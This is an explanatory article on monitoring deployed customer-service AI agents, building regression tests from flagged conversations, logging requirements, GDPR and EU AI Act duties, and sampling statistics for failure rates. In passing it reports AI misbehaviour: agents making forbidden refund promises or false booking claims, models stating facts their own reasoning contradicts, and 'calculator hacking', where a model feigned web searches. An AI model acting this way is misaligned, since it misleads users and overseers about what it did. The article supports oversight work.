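# Monitoring deployed AI agents and turning flagged conversations into pre-release tests

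## How monitoring and pre-release testing form a loop

A conversational AI agent is a language model with instructions and tools that let it talk with users and take actions such as looking up an order, changing a booking or issuing a refund. Banks, shops and delivery companies now use such agents for much of their customer service. Monitoring means examining what a released agent said and did. Pre-release testing means trying a new version on prepared situations before customers use it. Many companies turn failures found in monitoring into tests, use those tests to help decide which version to release, and then monitor the records that version produces.

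A transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of one conversation, including the agent's tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the conversation ends. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database has no reservation. Production traffic consists of real users' conversations with the released agent. The incumbent is the version those users currently have, and the candidate is its proposed replacement, which may run on a different model or differ only in its instructions or tools.

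In an invented example, a hotel-booking agent handles 100,000 conversations a week and in 200 of them promises a refund that the company's policy forbids. The prevalence of this failure, meaning its share of production traffic, is 0.2%. Conversations about refunds make up 5% of traffic (5,000 a week) and contain 90% of the failures (180). The agent therefore fails in 3.6% of refund conversations and in about 0.02% of the rest (20 of 95,000). The booking database may look normal after every one of these failures, because the agent promised a refund but took no action.

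### The stages in order

For the hotel company, one trip round the loop would go like this:

1. The company records each conversation as a transcript.
2. It draws a sample, since nobody can read 100,000 conversations a week.
3. A detector (a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model) goes through the sample and sets flags. A flag marks a transcript that may deserve review, and it is not yet a finding: a guest who demands money back and gets a correct refusal may trip the same detector.
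4. A reviewer reads the flagged transcript against the refund policy in force that day, and confirms the failure or dismisses the flag.
5. An engineer builds a test from the confirmed failure, with the guest's situation, the state of the booking and a criterion for passing.
6. The team runs the candidate on the new test and the older ones, several times each, because a language model can answer the same message differently on each run.
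7. Someone with authority over the release weighs the candidate's results against the incumbent's and decides.
8. The company releases the candidate, often to a fraction of users first.
9. It measures forbidden promises again in the new production traffic, which brings it back to the records.

Real systems change the order of some of these steps. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for the customer-service agent of Keeta, a food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. A screening model ranks conversations before the system chooses a limited number for full analysis, so flagging comes before most of the sampling. A separate review step must then confirm each failure. A candidate version must score at least as well as the deployed one in simulation, hold up against it in an online comparison, and get a person's approval.

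Keeta's loop also includes an easily overlooked step between review and test, which is identifying what caused the failure. The cause may be the model, the written procedure it was following, or a tool that returned something wrong. If the hotel's policy tool returned last year's refund rules, training the model to refuse more often would teach it to work around a broken tool, and it would keep doing so after someone fixed the tool.

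### What each half misses alone

In *Screen Before You Serve*, a study of customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) point out that hand-written tests cover only the scenarios someone wrote down and may miss tool states that real customers run into. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that people build tests around behaviors they have already seen or fear. The hotel team would surely write a test for a guest who cancels too late, but would be less likely to write one for a guest who asks about breakfast, complains about the last stay, and is promised money back without asking for it. The 20 failures outside the refund conversations are of this second kind.

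Monitoring can catch failures that nobody imagined in advance, but only after they have happened. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025), an account of NVIDIA's internal assistant for employees, says that systemic problems can go undetected until users complain. Even with a perfect detector, if reviewers saw its flags a week later, 200 hotel guests would receive a false promise first. Monitoring the incumbent also produces no transcripts of the candidate, which has not talked to anyone yet. A live A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns some customers to the candidate and compares results, does produce those transcripts, but it exposes those customers to whatever is wrong with the candidate.

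Without tests, Anthropic says, teams fall into a reactive cycle in which they wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it, and hope that nothing else broke. Combining monitoring with pre-release testing breaks that cycle for failures that have happened at least once. It helps less with a failure that only the candidate version produces, in a situation that no past user brought up, because the old transcripts and the tests made from them may not contain anything like it.

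### Monitoring and guardrails

A guardrail checks the reply before the user sees it, and can block it or make the agent write another. Monitoring grades the reply later, without changing it. The monitors in Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* typically sample and grade logged conversations every ten minutes, but by then the hotel guest has read the promise and may have closed the window.

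The effect of a detector's errors depends on when it runs. Suppose the hotel company has a detector that wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. If it runs as a monitor, reviewers lose some hours each week to 998 needless flags. If it runs as a guardrail, it interferes with those 998 conversations while the customers wait, about five for every real failure. According to hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, this is why guardrails tend to be fast, simple checks for clear-cut failures, such as leaked personal data, and why teams treat their false alarms as production bugs. A keyword list will do badly at judging whether a refund promise breaks policy, because that depends on the booking, the dates and the rate the guest paid.

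The two can still inform each other. NVIDIA's system stores guardrail check results with each response. A blocked promise never reached the guest, so it should not count toward the prevalence of promises guests received. But it does show that the agent was inclined to make one, and it is good material for a test.

### Transcripts for testing and transcripts for training

People in the industry often speak of a "data flywheel", usually meaning that user feedback is used to train the model further, and the improved model should then draw better feedback. Shukla and colleagues use the term this way, for a system that turned employees' thumbs-down ratings into training data. Building tests from transcripts uses the same material to measure the model rather than change it.

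A conversation used to train the candidate should not also be used to test it. If the hotel company trains the candidate on this week's 200 forbidden promises and then tests it on the same 200, a high score may only show that the model learned those cases, and next week's guests will phrase things differently. Jiang and colleagues train on confirmed failures but evaluate on a separate simulation test compiled from the current written procedures. Nubank's team did not train on its transcripts, but it similarly split 8,000 real conversations, using half to configure its simulators and holding back the other half for validation.

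An engineer can fit an agent's instructions to a set of tests without training the model. Suppose she runs twenty saved conversations and keeps rewording the instructions until all twenty pass. Those conversations are still useful for noticing if the old failure returns, but they are now weaker evidence of how the agent will treat new guests.

### Where the methods came from

When programmers fix a bug, they commonly add a test that reproduces it. They then rerun all the tests after each later change to catch regressions, meaning faults that have returned or things that have stopped working. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* applies this long-standing practice to agents by having the team that owned a production incident write a test for it, which then stays in the suite.

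The analogy fits agents less well, because their output varies from run to run and the user replies to them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) dealt with both difficulties. It used a language model to play the customer, following an instruction that the agent could not see. The agent got a policy document and tools that read and changed the database of an imaginary shop or airline. The 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks were written so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one correct final state of the database. An agent passed if it left the database in that state and its messages contained the required facts.

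To measure consistency, Yao and colleagues ran each task many times. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimated chance that it would succeed in all of $k$ trials is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over the tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try and about 35% of airline tasks. Its chance of passing a retail task eight times out of eight was about 25%. Had every retail task been equally hard, with a 61% chance each time, eight straight passes would have happened only about 2% of the time. So the failures were bunched: the model could do some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever. For anyone collecting failures from production this is encouraging, since bunched failures are easier to find again and to name.

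Those scores are old, and the benchmark has changed since. It gained a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark modeled on it, reports that some tasks are still unsolvable or lack a single correct answer. In the hotel example, an agent could make a forbidden promise and still pass under the original scoring, because the promise changes no database entry and removes no required fact from the agent's messages. Catching it requires a check on what the agent said, for instance by a grader, a language model with fixed instructions for labeling a transcript for one kind of failure.

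### Whether a failure recurs and how often failures occur

A regression test checks whether a known failure comes back. Anthropic says a suite of these tests should pass at nearly 100%, so that any drop signals that something broke. Estimating how often users will encounter failures is a different purpose, but OpenAI observes that companies have generally tried to use the same pre-release tests for both.

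Suppose the hotel team saves 50 of its confirmed failures as tests, runs the candidate once on each, and sees it make a forbidden promise in 5. Because the team chose those conversations for having gone wrong, the 10% failure rate doesn't predict how often the candidate will fail with all guests, or with guests who ask about refunds. It also doesn't show that the candidate is ten times better than the incumbent, which would probably handle some of the 50 correctly by luck if the team ran it on them again. If the incumbent failed 20 on that rerun, the fair comparison would be 20 failures against 5. The candidate may also make forbidden promises in conversations that the incumbent handled well, which these 50 tests don't cover.

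A clean result needs similar care, because an incumbent that fails a test one time in ten will still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time with nothing fixed.

To estimate how often an agent fails, a team needs conversations that match the proportions of production traffic, or a correction where they do not. If a team tested only refund conversations, found failures in 3.6% of them and reported this as the agent's overall rate, its figure would be 18 times the true rate. OpenAI replays recent conversations with the candidate and counts the failures, which gives a forecast it can check against real traffic after release. Rare failures hardly appear in a representative sample, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If the hotel agent read out another guest's card number once in two million conversations, or about once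 in twenty weeks, a sample of practical size would probably not include it, but the company would still want a written test for it.

The distinction also affects how to read published results. Jiang and colleagues report that the rate of confirmed failures at Keeta fell from 6.42% to 1.97% over five rounds of improvement. They measured this on a fixed set of simulated cases designed to cover the decision points in the company's procedures. The rate is therefore a sound way to compare versions on those cases, but it doesn't estimate the share of Keeta's customers who will encounter a failure. For live traffic they compute a separate rate, which they treat as a lower bound because it leaves out any failures in conversations that never reached full review.

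## What is recorded and who may use it

Some failures are never reviewed because the company kept too little of the conversation to judge what happened, or has no permission to use what it kept.

Suppose the hotel company changed its cancellation terms in 2026. Guests who booked by 1 March can cancel free of charge until 24 hours before arrival, while guests who booked later must cancel at least seven days ahead. A guest who booked on 2 March for arrival on 12 June writes on 10 June to cancel, and the agent wrongly promises a full refund. The agent looked up her booking, but the tool returned the booking date as "02/03/2026", with the day first, and the agent read it as 3 February.

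### What a transcript needs before it can become a test

A log of the messages alone would contain a request and a promise, but not the misread date. The company needs more than the messages to confirm this failure, explain it and test for it.

| Item in the record | In the refund dispute | What goes wrong later without it |
|---|---|---|
| All messages, in order, with the author of each | The guest's request and the agent's promise | A reviewer cannot establish what the agent promised |
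| Tool calls, with arguments and results | The booking lookup and the date it returned | An engineer cannot tell a wrong date from a misread one |
| Model version and sampling settings | The model that answered on 10 June | The team cannot rerun the incumbent for comparison with the candidate |
| Version of the prompt (the agent's instructions) | Any instruction on how to read dates | A replay may use other instructions, and nobody knows which change fixed the fault |
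| Tool versions | The day-first date format | A simulated tool may return dates in a format that avoids the failure |
| Policy documents in force | The seven-day rule and its cut-off | A reviewer judges the promise by the wrong rule |
| Timestamps | 10 June, two days before arrival | A reviewer cannot check the deadline, and the team cannot match failures to releases |
| State of outside records | The booking, the rate paid, earlier refunds | The test has no answer when the candidate looks up something the incumbent did not |

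At NVIDIA, Shukla and colleagues log the steps between question and answer, including the assistant's rewording of each question and the documents it retrieved. When an employee asked about the role of the "RESS planning team", the assistant found no answer. It had reworded RESS as "Resource Planning", although at NVIDIA the letters stand for Real Estate & Site Services. An engineer who saw only the question and the failed answer might have looked for a missing document.

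Long conversations can also be hard to piece together. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which proposes a database designed around agent records, notes that stored requests may lack an identifier tying them to one session. In a month of records from Zheng and Yang's production system, consecutive requests from the same workflow could be hours or days apart. If the hotel guest returns on 14 June to ask where her money is, and the agent now correctly says that no refund is due, a reviewer who sees only the second exchange will find nothing wrong with it.

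Zheng and Yang also describe agents that replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. An agent can then break a rule because the summary left out the message that stated it. A reviewer who saw only the full history would think the agent had ignored a rule it was given. So the record needs both the original messages and the text the model received.

### Versions and outside records

A model's name is not enough to identify the agent, because companies edit the prompt and tools without changing the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared how much failure rates varied while one model was in production with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation was larger within a model's deployment than between neighboring deployments,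 but the opposite was true for the most variable categories. They caution that prompt updates and other adjustments made during deployment confound the comparison. A company that stores the prompt version with every transcript can start to separate these causes.

Labels need version records too. If the hotel company rewrites its definition of a forbidden promise in August, it has to know which labels were based on the old one. Zheng and Yang propose storing each automated judgment with the input it evaluated, the model that made it and the criterion used.

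The state of outside records is the hardest item to keep, because databases change. By July the guest's booking may read "cancelled, no refund due". If the test queried the live database, the candidate would see this entry and the case would become trivially easy. Logged tool results solve only part of the problem, since they cover only the queries the incumbent made. If the candidate also checks whether the guest has received a goodwill refund before, the transcript won't contain the result. The company needs either a snapshot of the relevant records or a database that can return their values as of 10 June.

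Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depends on the files it works with, so rebuilding its tools' environment requires the full state of the code. Williams and colleagues studied about 120,000 Codex conversations from OpenAI's own employees, sampled only from traffic for which they had that state. If agents fail more often in messy projects that are hard to reconstruct, such a sample will understate how often they fail.

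### Conversations missing from the usable record

For its main study OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues took them only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that stay out of the user's history;
- traffic from OpenAI's employees;
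- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to organizations;
- the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models;
- Codex, apart from the separate study of employee traffic;
- conversations with file attachments, which their processing system could not handle.

They say their rates best represent this filtered slice. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is still fair within it, because both come from the same kinds of conversation. But the rates don't represent all of ChatGPT, and they represent customer-service agents even less well. A company that builds such an agent on an OpenAI model would normally use the API, so the main study contains no traffic from agents like the hotel's. The study is good evidence that the method can work, but it only weakly indicates how often a company's own agent fails.

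Excluding temporary chats and conversations with attached files could raise or lower the measured failure rate, because failures may be more or less common in them than in other conversations. People may choose a temporary chat for subjects they want to keep private, and they attach files when they want help with a particular document.

Suppose the hotel company cannot process conversations with attachments, which make up 10,000 of its 100,000 conversations a week. Guests tend to attach receipts and medical certificates when they want their money back, and the conversations with attachments contain 80 of the week's 200 forbidden promises. The other 90,000 conversations contain 120, so the company would report a prevalence of 0.13% instead of 0.2%, which is a third too low.

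Reading more of the 90,000 would reduce sampling error, the chance variation in an estimate from a limited sample, but it would bring the estimate closer to 0.13% rather than 0.2%. Without assumptions about the other 10,000, the company can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.12% (if none of them failed) and 10.12% (if all of them did). It should therefore report the number of excluded conversations and the reason for excluding them along with the rate. Occasional manual review of conversations with attachments, where lawful, would narrow the range a great deal.

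### De-identification and the booking date

OpenAI de-identified its conversations before using them by automatically removing account-linked identifiers and identifiable information. Williams and colleagues do not report how this affected the failure rates. They reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations and compared the results with production, but that comparison would combine any effect of the missing details with the effects of every other difference between the test environment and the real one.

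In the refund dispute, if the software replaces every date with a placeholder, a reviewer can no longer tell whether the promise broke the policy. The candidate also has no date to misread, so it may well pass the test even though it still has the fault.

A gentler method moves all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. If the dates move back 40 days, the booking date becomes 21 January. That is before the real policy's cut-off, so the forbidden promise becomes a correct one. The team can fix this by moving the cut-off too. But the tool now returns "21/01/2026", which can't be read month-first because there is no month 21, so the conversation no longer contains the ambiguity that caused the failure.

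An invented case would work if it kept the same structure, with a cut-off on 1 May, a booking on "02/05/2026" and a cancellation two days before arrival. If the day and month are swapped, the booking date becomes 5 February, which again falls before the cut-off. But someone can write this case only after learning that the date format caused the failure, so the company needs to keep the original, under restricted access, until someone has diagnosed the fault. Before deleting the original, the team can run the incumbent several times on both versions. If it fails eight times in ten on the original and never on the rewritten case, the rewriting probably removed the cause of the failure.

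A booking number, by contrast, must have the same replacement everywhere in the transcript, because the agent copies the number from the guest's message into the tool call. If the software puts one substitute in the message and another in the call, the agent will appear to have looked up the wrong booking, and a reviewer may record a failure that never happened.

Removing names and numbers may not be enough to hide the guest's identity. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites earlier research warning that timestamps and activity details can help a third party identify users. The test needs the dates on which the guest booked (2 March), was due to arrive (12 June) and cancelled (10 June), but anyone with the hotel's reservation list could probably use them to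 identify her.

Some companies store less from the outset. NVIDIA's policies restricted the storage of complete question-and-answer pairs, even for an assistant that served only its own employees. Shukla and colleagues say this limited how thoroughly they could analyze failures.

### What the developer and the deploying company each hold

Often one company trains a model and another deploys an agent built on it. The hotel company holds the booking database, the refund terms and the payment records, and it hears from the guest when the money doesn't arrive. The model's developer receives the text that the agent sends to the model, which usually includes the earlier messages and tool results. It also knows exactly which model answered and with what settings. But it does not see whether the hotel paid the refund, and its contract may forbid it to study the text.

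The developer may also be the only one with access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its reply. OpenAI does not make the raw version public. Williams and colleagues track a failure category called fabricated facts, which covers information that the model presents as true although its chain of thought indicates otherwise. A company that receives only the reply can catch a false statement by checking it against its own records, but it cannot tell whether the statement fits that definition. Williams and colleagues also graded replayed public chats with and without the chain of thought. Across their misalignment categories, the average estimate was off from the production rate by a factor of 2.5 with it and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company may therefore be able to estimate a rough rate without the chain of thought,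 but the missing reasoning could matter much more for deciding whether an agent knew that it was giving a guest false information.

Rao and colleagues found the same fragmentation across the industry. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. One obstacle in that literature is that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. Participants also complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring. The report documents these problems but does not set a standard, so companies cannot yet use it as a list of fields to log.

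The practical option for the hotel company is to keep its own complete transcripts. It can then send the developer a rewritten case that reproduces the failure without sharing the guest's data.

### Logging and monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging and monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and systems connected with products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A bank's agent might qualify if it decides who gets a loan, but a hotel's refund agent normally would not.

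The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds an agent on a rented model and runs it under its own name may be both. In the 2024 text, the main duties are these:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events over its lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring after release.
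- Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation, to inform the provider where relevant, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect, document and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

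Article 12 is about recording events and doesn't list prompt versions, tool results or the state of outside databases, so a bank could plausibly comply with it and still be unable to turn a failed conversation into a test.

Most of these rules are not yet binding. In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

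Articles 12 and 26 are in the postponed sections. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed Section 1, so its duties also appear to be postponed until the new dates. The amended Article 72 still requires a written monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

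Another transitional rule exempts systems already on the market before a cut-off date from the high-risk requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly. A bank that replaces the model under its agent every few months would have to check whether each candidate model counts as a significant design change.

The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office order a company to keep the data and documents needed to check its compliance. With some exceptions, this power covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It could apply to ChatGPT, but would not normally apply to a hotel that uses another company's model.

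### Data-protection limits on reuse

A company required to keep a log is not automatically allowed to test with it. Apart from two specific provisions, the amended AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected. The GDPR allows companies to collect personal data only for specified purposes and bars later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. Companies must also hold no more data than the purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

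The hotel guest gave her booking details to cancel a stay. Whether the company may reuse the conversation to test a new agent depends on what it told her, the legal basis it relies on, and how closely the new purpose relates to the original one. Replacing her name with a code (pseudonymization) counts in the company's favor, but the transcript remains personal data as long as someone can use other information to link the code back to her.

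In some circumstances she can also demand that the company erase her data, including any copy in a test suite. To find that copy, the company needs a link from each test to its source transcript. Without these links, the conversation could stay in the suite for years after the original log is deleted.

The law is stricter about special categories of data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin. A guest who explains a late cancellation by describing an illness puts such data into the transcript. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies, in exceptional cases, to process this data to detect and correct bias, for instance if an agent treats guests with disabilities worse than others. The article covers high-risk systems and, under narrower conditions, other systems. Companies may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must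 delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A regression test stays in the suite after the fix, so the team would have to rebuild it with an invented guest before the deletion deadline.

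## Choosing which conversations to sample

The hotel company now keeps complete transcripts of its 100,000 conversations a week, but its reviewers have time to read only about 500. Depending on how the company picks those 500, its reviewers may learn how often the agent fails, what its failures look like, or some of both.

### Uniform, stratified and targeted samples

In a uniform sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so failures should appear roughly as often as they do in production traffic. The sample may also contain kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, because selection doesn't depend on what anyone expects to find.

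For a stratified sample, the team sorts all the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number at random from each. The hotel might separate refund conversations from the rest, because a uniform sample of 500 would contain only about 25 of them, too few to estimate their failure rate reliably. With a stratified sample, the team can measure the failure rate in a small group and still work out the overall rate, as long as it corrects for sampling some groups more heavily than others.

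A targeted sample consists of conversations that looked suspicious, perhaps because a guest complained or a detector flagged them. It quickly provides examples of a failure and helps show how it happens. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends targeted sampling for rare failures, using clues such as a particular sequence of tool calls, an unusually long transcript or repeated attempts at the same step. But if 30 of 100 targeted conversations are failures, the company still doesn't know how many of the 100,000 conversations failed.

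The clues also miss some problems. Husain and Shankar point out that negative feedback reveals only the problems users report, and that a classifier favors the kinds of problems it was built to find, so they advise including some random transcripts in every batch. For example, a guest who has just been promised a refund she isn't owed has no reason to complain, so a sample of complaints would miss most forbidden promises until the refunds failed to arrive.

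To estimate prevalence, the team has to know each sampled conversation's probability of selection. If conversation $i$ had probability $\pi_i$, it stands for $1/\pi_i$ conversations in the traffic, and this number is its weight. The estimated prevalence is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations in the traffic, $S$ is the sample, and $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ failed and 0 if it did not. The formula assumes that reviewers label every conversation correctly. It also requires that every conversation had some chance of selection, so it can't make up for traffic that the company excluded altogether.

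A company can use clues to choose conversations and still estimate prevalence, as long as it knows each conversation's probability of being selected. For example, it can draw a stratified sample by choosing 300 conversations at random from those a detector flagged and 200 at random from the rest. It can't compute a prevalence if a reviewer browses the flagged conversations and picks the interesting ones. Active learning, which Husain and Shankar describe, can cause the same problem because software uses the labels so far to choose what the reviewer should read next. Unless the software draws at random and records the probabilities, the company can estimate prevalence only from the random part of the batch.

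The company must also decide whether to count conversations or replies. Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly and report failures per 100,000 replies, so a conversation with twenty user messages is ten times as likely to supply a sampled message as a conversation with two. If the hotel's conversations average four replies and each of the 200 failed conversations contains one forbidden promise, the failure rate is 0.2% of conversations but 0.05% of replies. Anyone comparing the hotel's rate with a published one needs to know whether it counts conversations or replies.

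### Five hundred conversations, drawn two ways

If 0.2% of conversations contain a forbidden promise, a uniform sample of 500 will include one such conversation on average. The probability that it includes none is $0.998^{500}$, or about 37%, so the team has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the team would have to read about 1,500 conversations.

Measuring the failure rate takes far more reading than finding one example. The estimate's typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures expected in the sample. For a 10% error, the hotel would need a sample with about 100 failures, which would take 50,000 conversations, or half the week's traffic.

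Now suppose the team reads 300 refund conversations and 200 others. With 3.6% of refund conversations failing, it should find about 11 failures among the 300, and most likely none among the 200:

| Group | Conversations in the week | Sampled | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures in the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 5,000 | 300 | 16.7 | 11 | 183 |
| Other | 95,000 | 200 | 475 | 0 | 0 |

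The estimate is 183 failures in 100,000 conversations, or about 0.18%. This is close to the true figure, although the 20 failures outside the refund group contributed nothing to it.

The 200 other conversations have about a 4% chance of including at least one of those 20. If they include one, it represents 475 conversations and raises the estimate to about 0.66%, more than three times the true rate. The method is unbiased because, over many repetitions, the frequent slight underestimates and occasional large overestimates would average out to 0.2%. But the company draws only one sample that week. If it finds that single failure, it should read more non-refund conversations before announcing that the failure rate has tripled. In a sample of 2,000 of them, one failure would represent only 47.5 conversations and add about 0.05 percentage points to the estimate.

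Even so, the stratified sample is the better use of 500 readings, because its estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for the uniform sample. Although the non-refund conversations contain only a tenth of the failures, they account for about three-quarters of the remaining variance because the team has read such a small share of them. The estimate of the overall rate would be most precise if the team read about 200 refund conversations and 300 others. But that would lower the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.10 points and would yield about seven failures instead of eleven, so a team that also wants examples for its tests might reasonably keep the original split.

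Strata help most when they separate conversations with different failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on question templates in which names and numbers could vary. Failures were concentrated at a few values of certain numbers but spread roughly evenly over names, drinks and locations. The hotel's agent, which read 2 March as 3 February, can make this mistake only if the day of the month is 12 or less. It would therefore be useful to group bookings by whether the day is 12 or less, but not by the guest's surname.

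### What a sample without failures proves

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of operations without a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula: if an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$, for $n$ above 30. This is the "rule of three". It comes from asking how high the true rate $p$ could be before a clean sample became a less than 5% chance:

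$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the hotel team finds no forbidden promises in a uniform sample of 500, it can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 0.6%. That limit is three times the true rate. The team could honestly report the limit, but not that the problem had gone away. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* similarly gives a failure rate of 0 to 5.3 in a million, instead of zero, for models that never failed on a template.

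In the stratified sample, none of the 200 non-refund conversations contained a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% in that group. That rate would mean 1,425 failures a week, seven times the true total for all conversations. The team should report this limit along with the estimate of 0.18%, because the estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain the failure rate is for 95% of its traffic.

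*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding up such limits gives a combined limit that is too pessimistic. Suppose the company splits its non-refund conversations into ten topics of equal size and reads 20 from each without finding a failure. The upper limit for each topic is about 14%, so averaging the ten limits gives 14% overall. Treated as a single sample, the same 200 conversations give an upper limit of 1.5%. The 14% figure would be right only if every topic's failure rate were at its upper limit, and in that case finding no failures in 200 conversations would be almost impossible.

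An upper limit can also mislead if a team uses it as an estimate. Suppose the hotel tries a candidate on 300 representative conversations and sees no failures. The upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, five times the incumbent's known rate of 0.2%, so a team that compared these two numbers would reject the candidate even though it never failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that limits chosen for caution can backfire in this way, and recommends combining the new data with existing knowledge. The hotel could, for example, count its experience with the incumbent as 1,000 conversations with two failures. Adding the 300 conversations without failures gives an estimate of 2 in 1,300, or 0.15%. The weight of 1,000 reflects a judgment of how closely the candidate resembles the incumbent. If the candidate runs on an entirely new model, the team should count that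 experience for less.

Williams and colleagues have a practical reason to avoid zeros, since they compare rates by dividing one by the other. They replace $K$ failures in $N$ cases with the rate

$$\frac{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N + 1},$$

which turns zero failures in 500 into 0.1%. This works for one large uniform sample, but it would be a bad idea to apply it separately to thinly sampled groups. In the hotel's stratified sample it would add about 236 imaginary failures to the non-refund group, more than the 200 real failures in the week.

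### OpenAI's threshold for unknown failures

The hotel knows that it is looking for forbidden promises. OpenAI also wanted to know how common a new kind of misbehavior could be without its audit noticing. Williams and colleagues therefore computed a detectable-incidence threshold, $\theta_\star$, for GPT-5.4's production traffic. It is the smallest prevalence $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{M_{\max}}.$$

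The left side is the probability that a failure with prevalence $\theta$ appears fewer than $m$ times in $N$ sampled items. The inputs were:

- $N$, about 700,000 conversations, from 12 to 26 March 2026;
- $m = 10$, the number of occurrences at which they assume the audit will notice a new type of failure;
- $M_{\max} = 10$, the largest number of new types they allowed for;
- $\alpha = 0.05$, the accepted chance of missing any of those types if they are at or above the threshold.

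The right side is 5% divided among ten possible types, or 0.5%, which keeps the total chance of a miss within 5% even if all ten exist. The result is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. A failure at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 such samples.

The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004% for the same sample, almost seven times lower. Its limit is lower because it covers only one failure, defined in advance, and assumes that reviewers would recognize a single case. Requiring ten occurrences raises the average number needed in the sample from 3 to about 16, and allowing for ten types of failure raises it to 20.

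The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type of misbehavior. This supports the claim that no new type was as common as one in 35,000, but only if the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times. Williams and colleagues assume that it doesn't. Their evidence is that their automated audit, applied in retrospect to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, would have found "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They call this limited evidence from one relatively prevalent behavior. In GPT-5.4's traffic the same behavior occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, twelve times the one-in-35,000 threshold, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch a failure that appears only ten times in 700,000. If the audit recognized only half of all occurrences and still needed to recognize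 ten, the threshold would double.

A failure rate below the threshold could still mean many failures. On a service that sends a billion replies a day, one in 35,000 is almost 29,000 replies. The hotel has only 500 conversations, so the same inputs would give a threshold of about 4%. If its reviewers could recognize a new type of failure from a single case, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Careful reading can therefore partly make up for a small company's limited sample, but even so, the company will probably miss a new problem that affects one guest in a thousand.

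### How far back to sample

Failure rates also change while a version is in use, and in OpenAI's data they often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This may be partly because people ask about different things from week to week.

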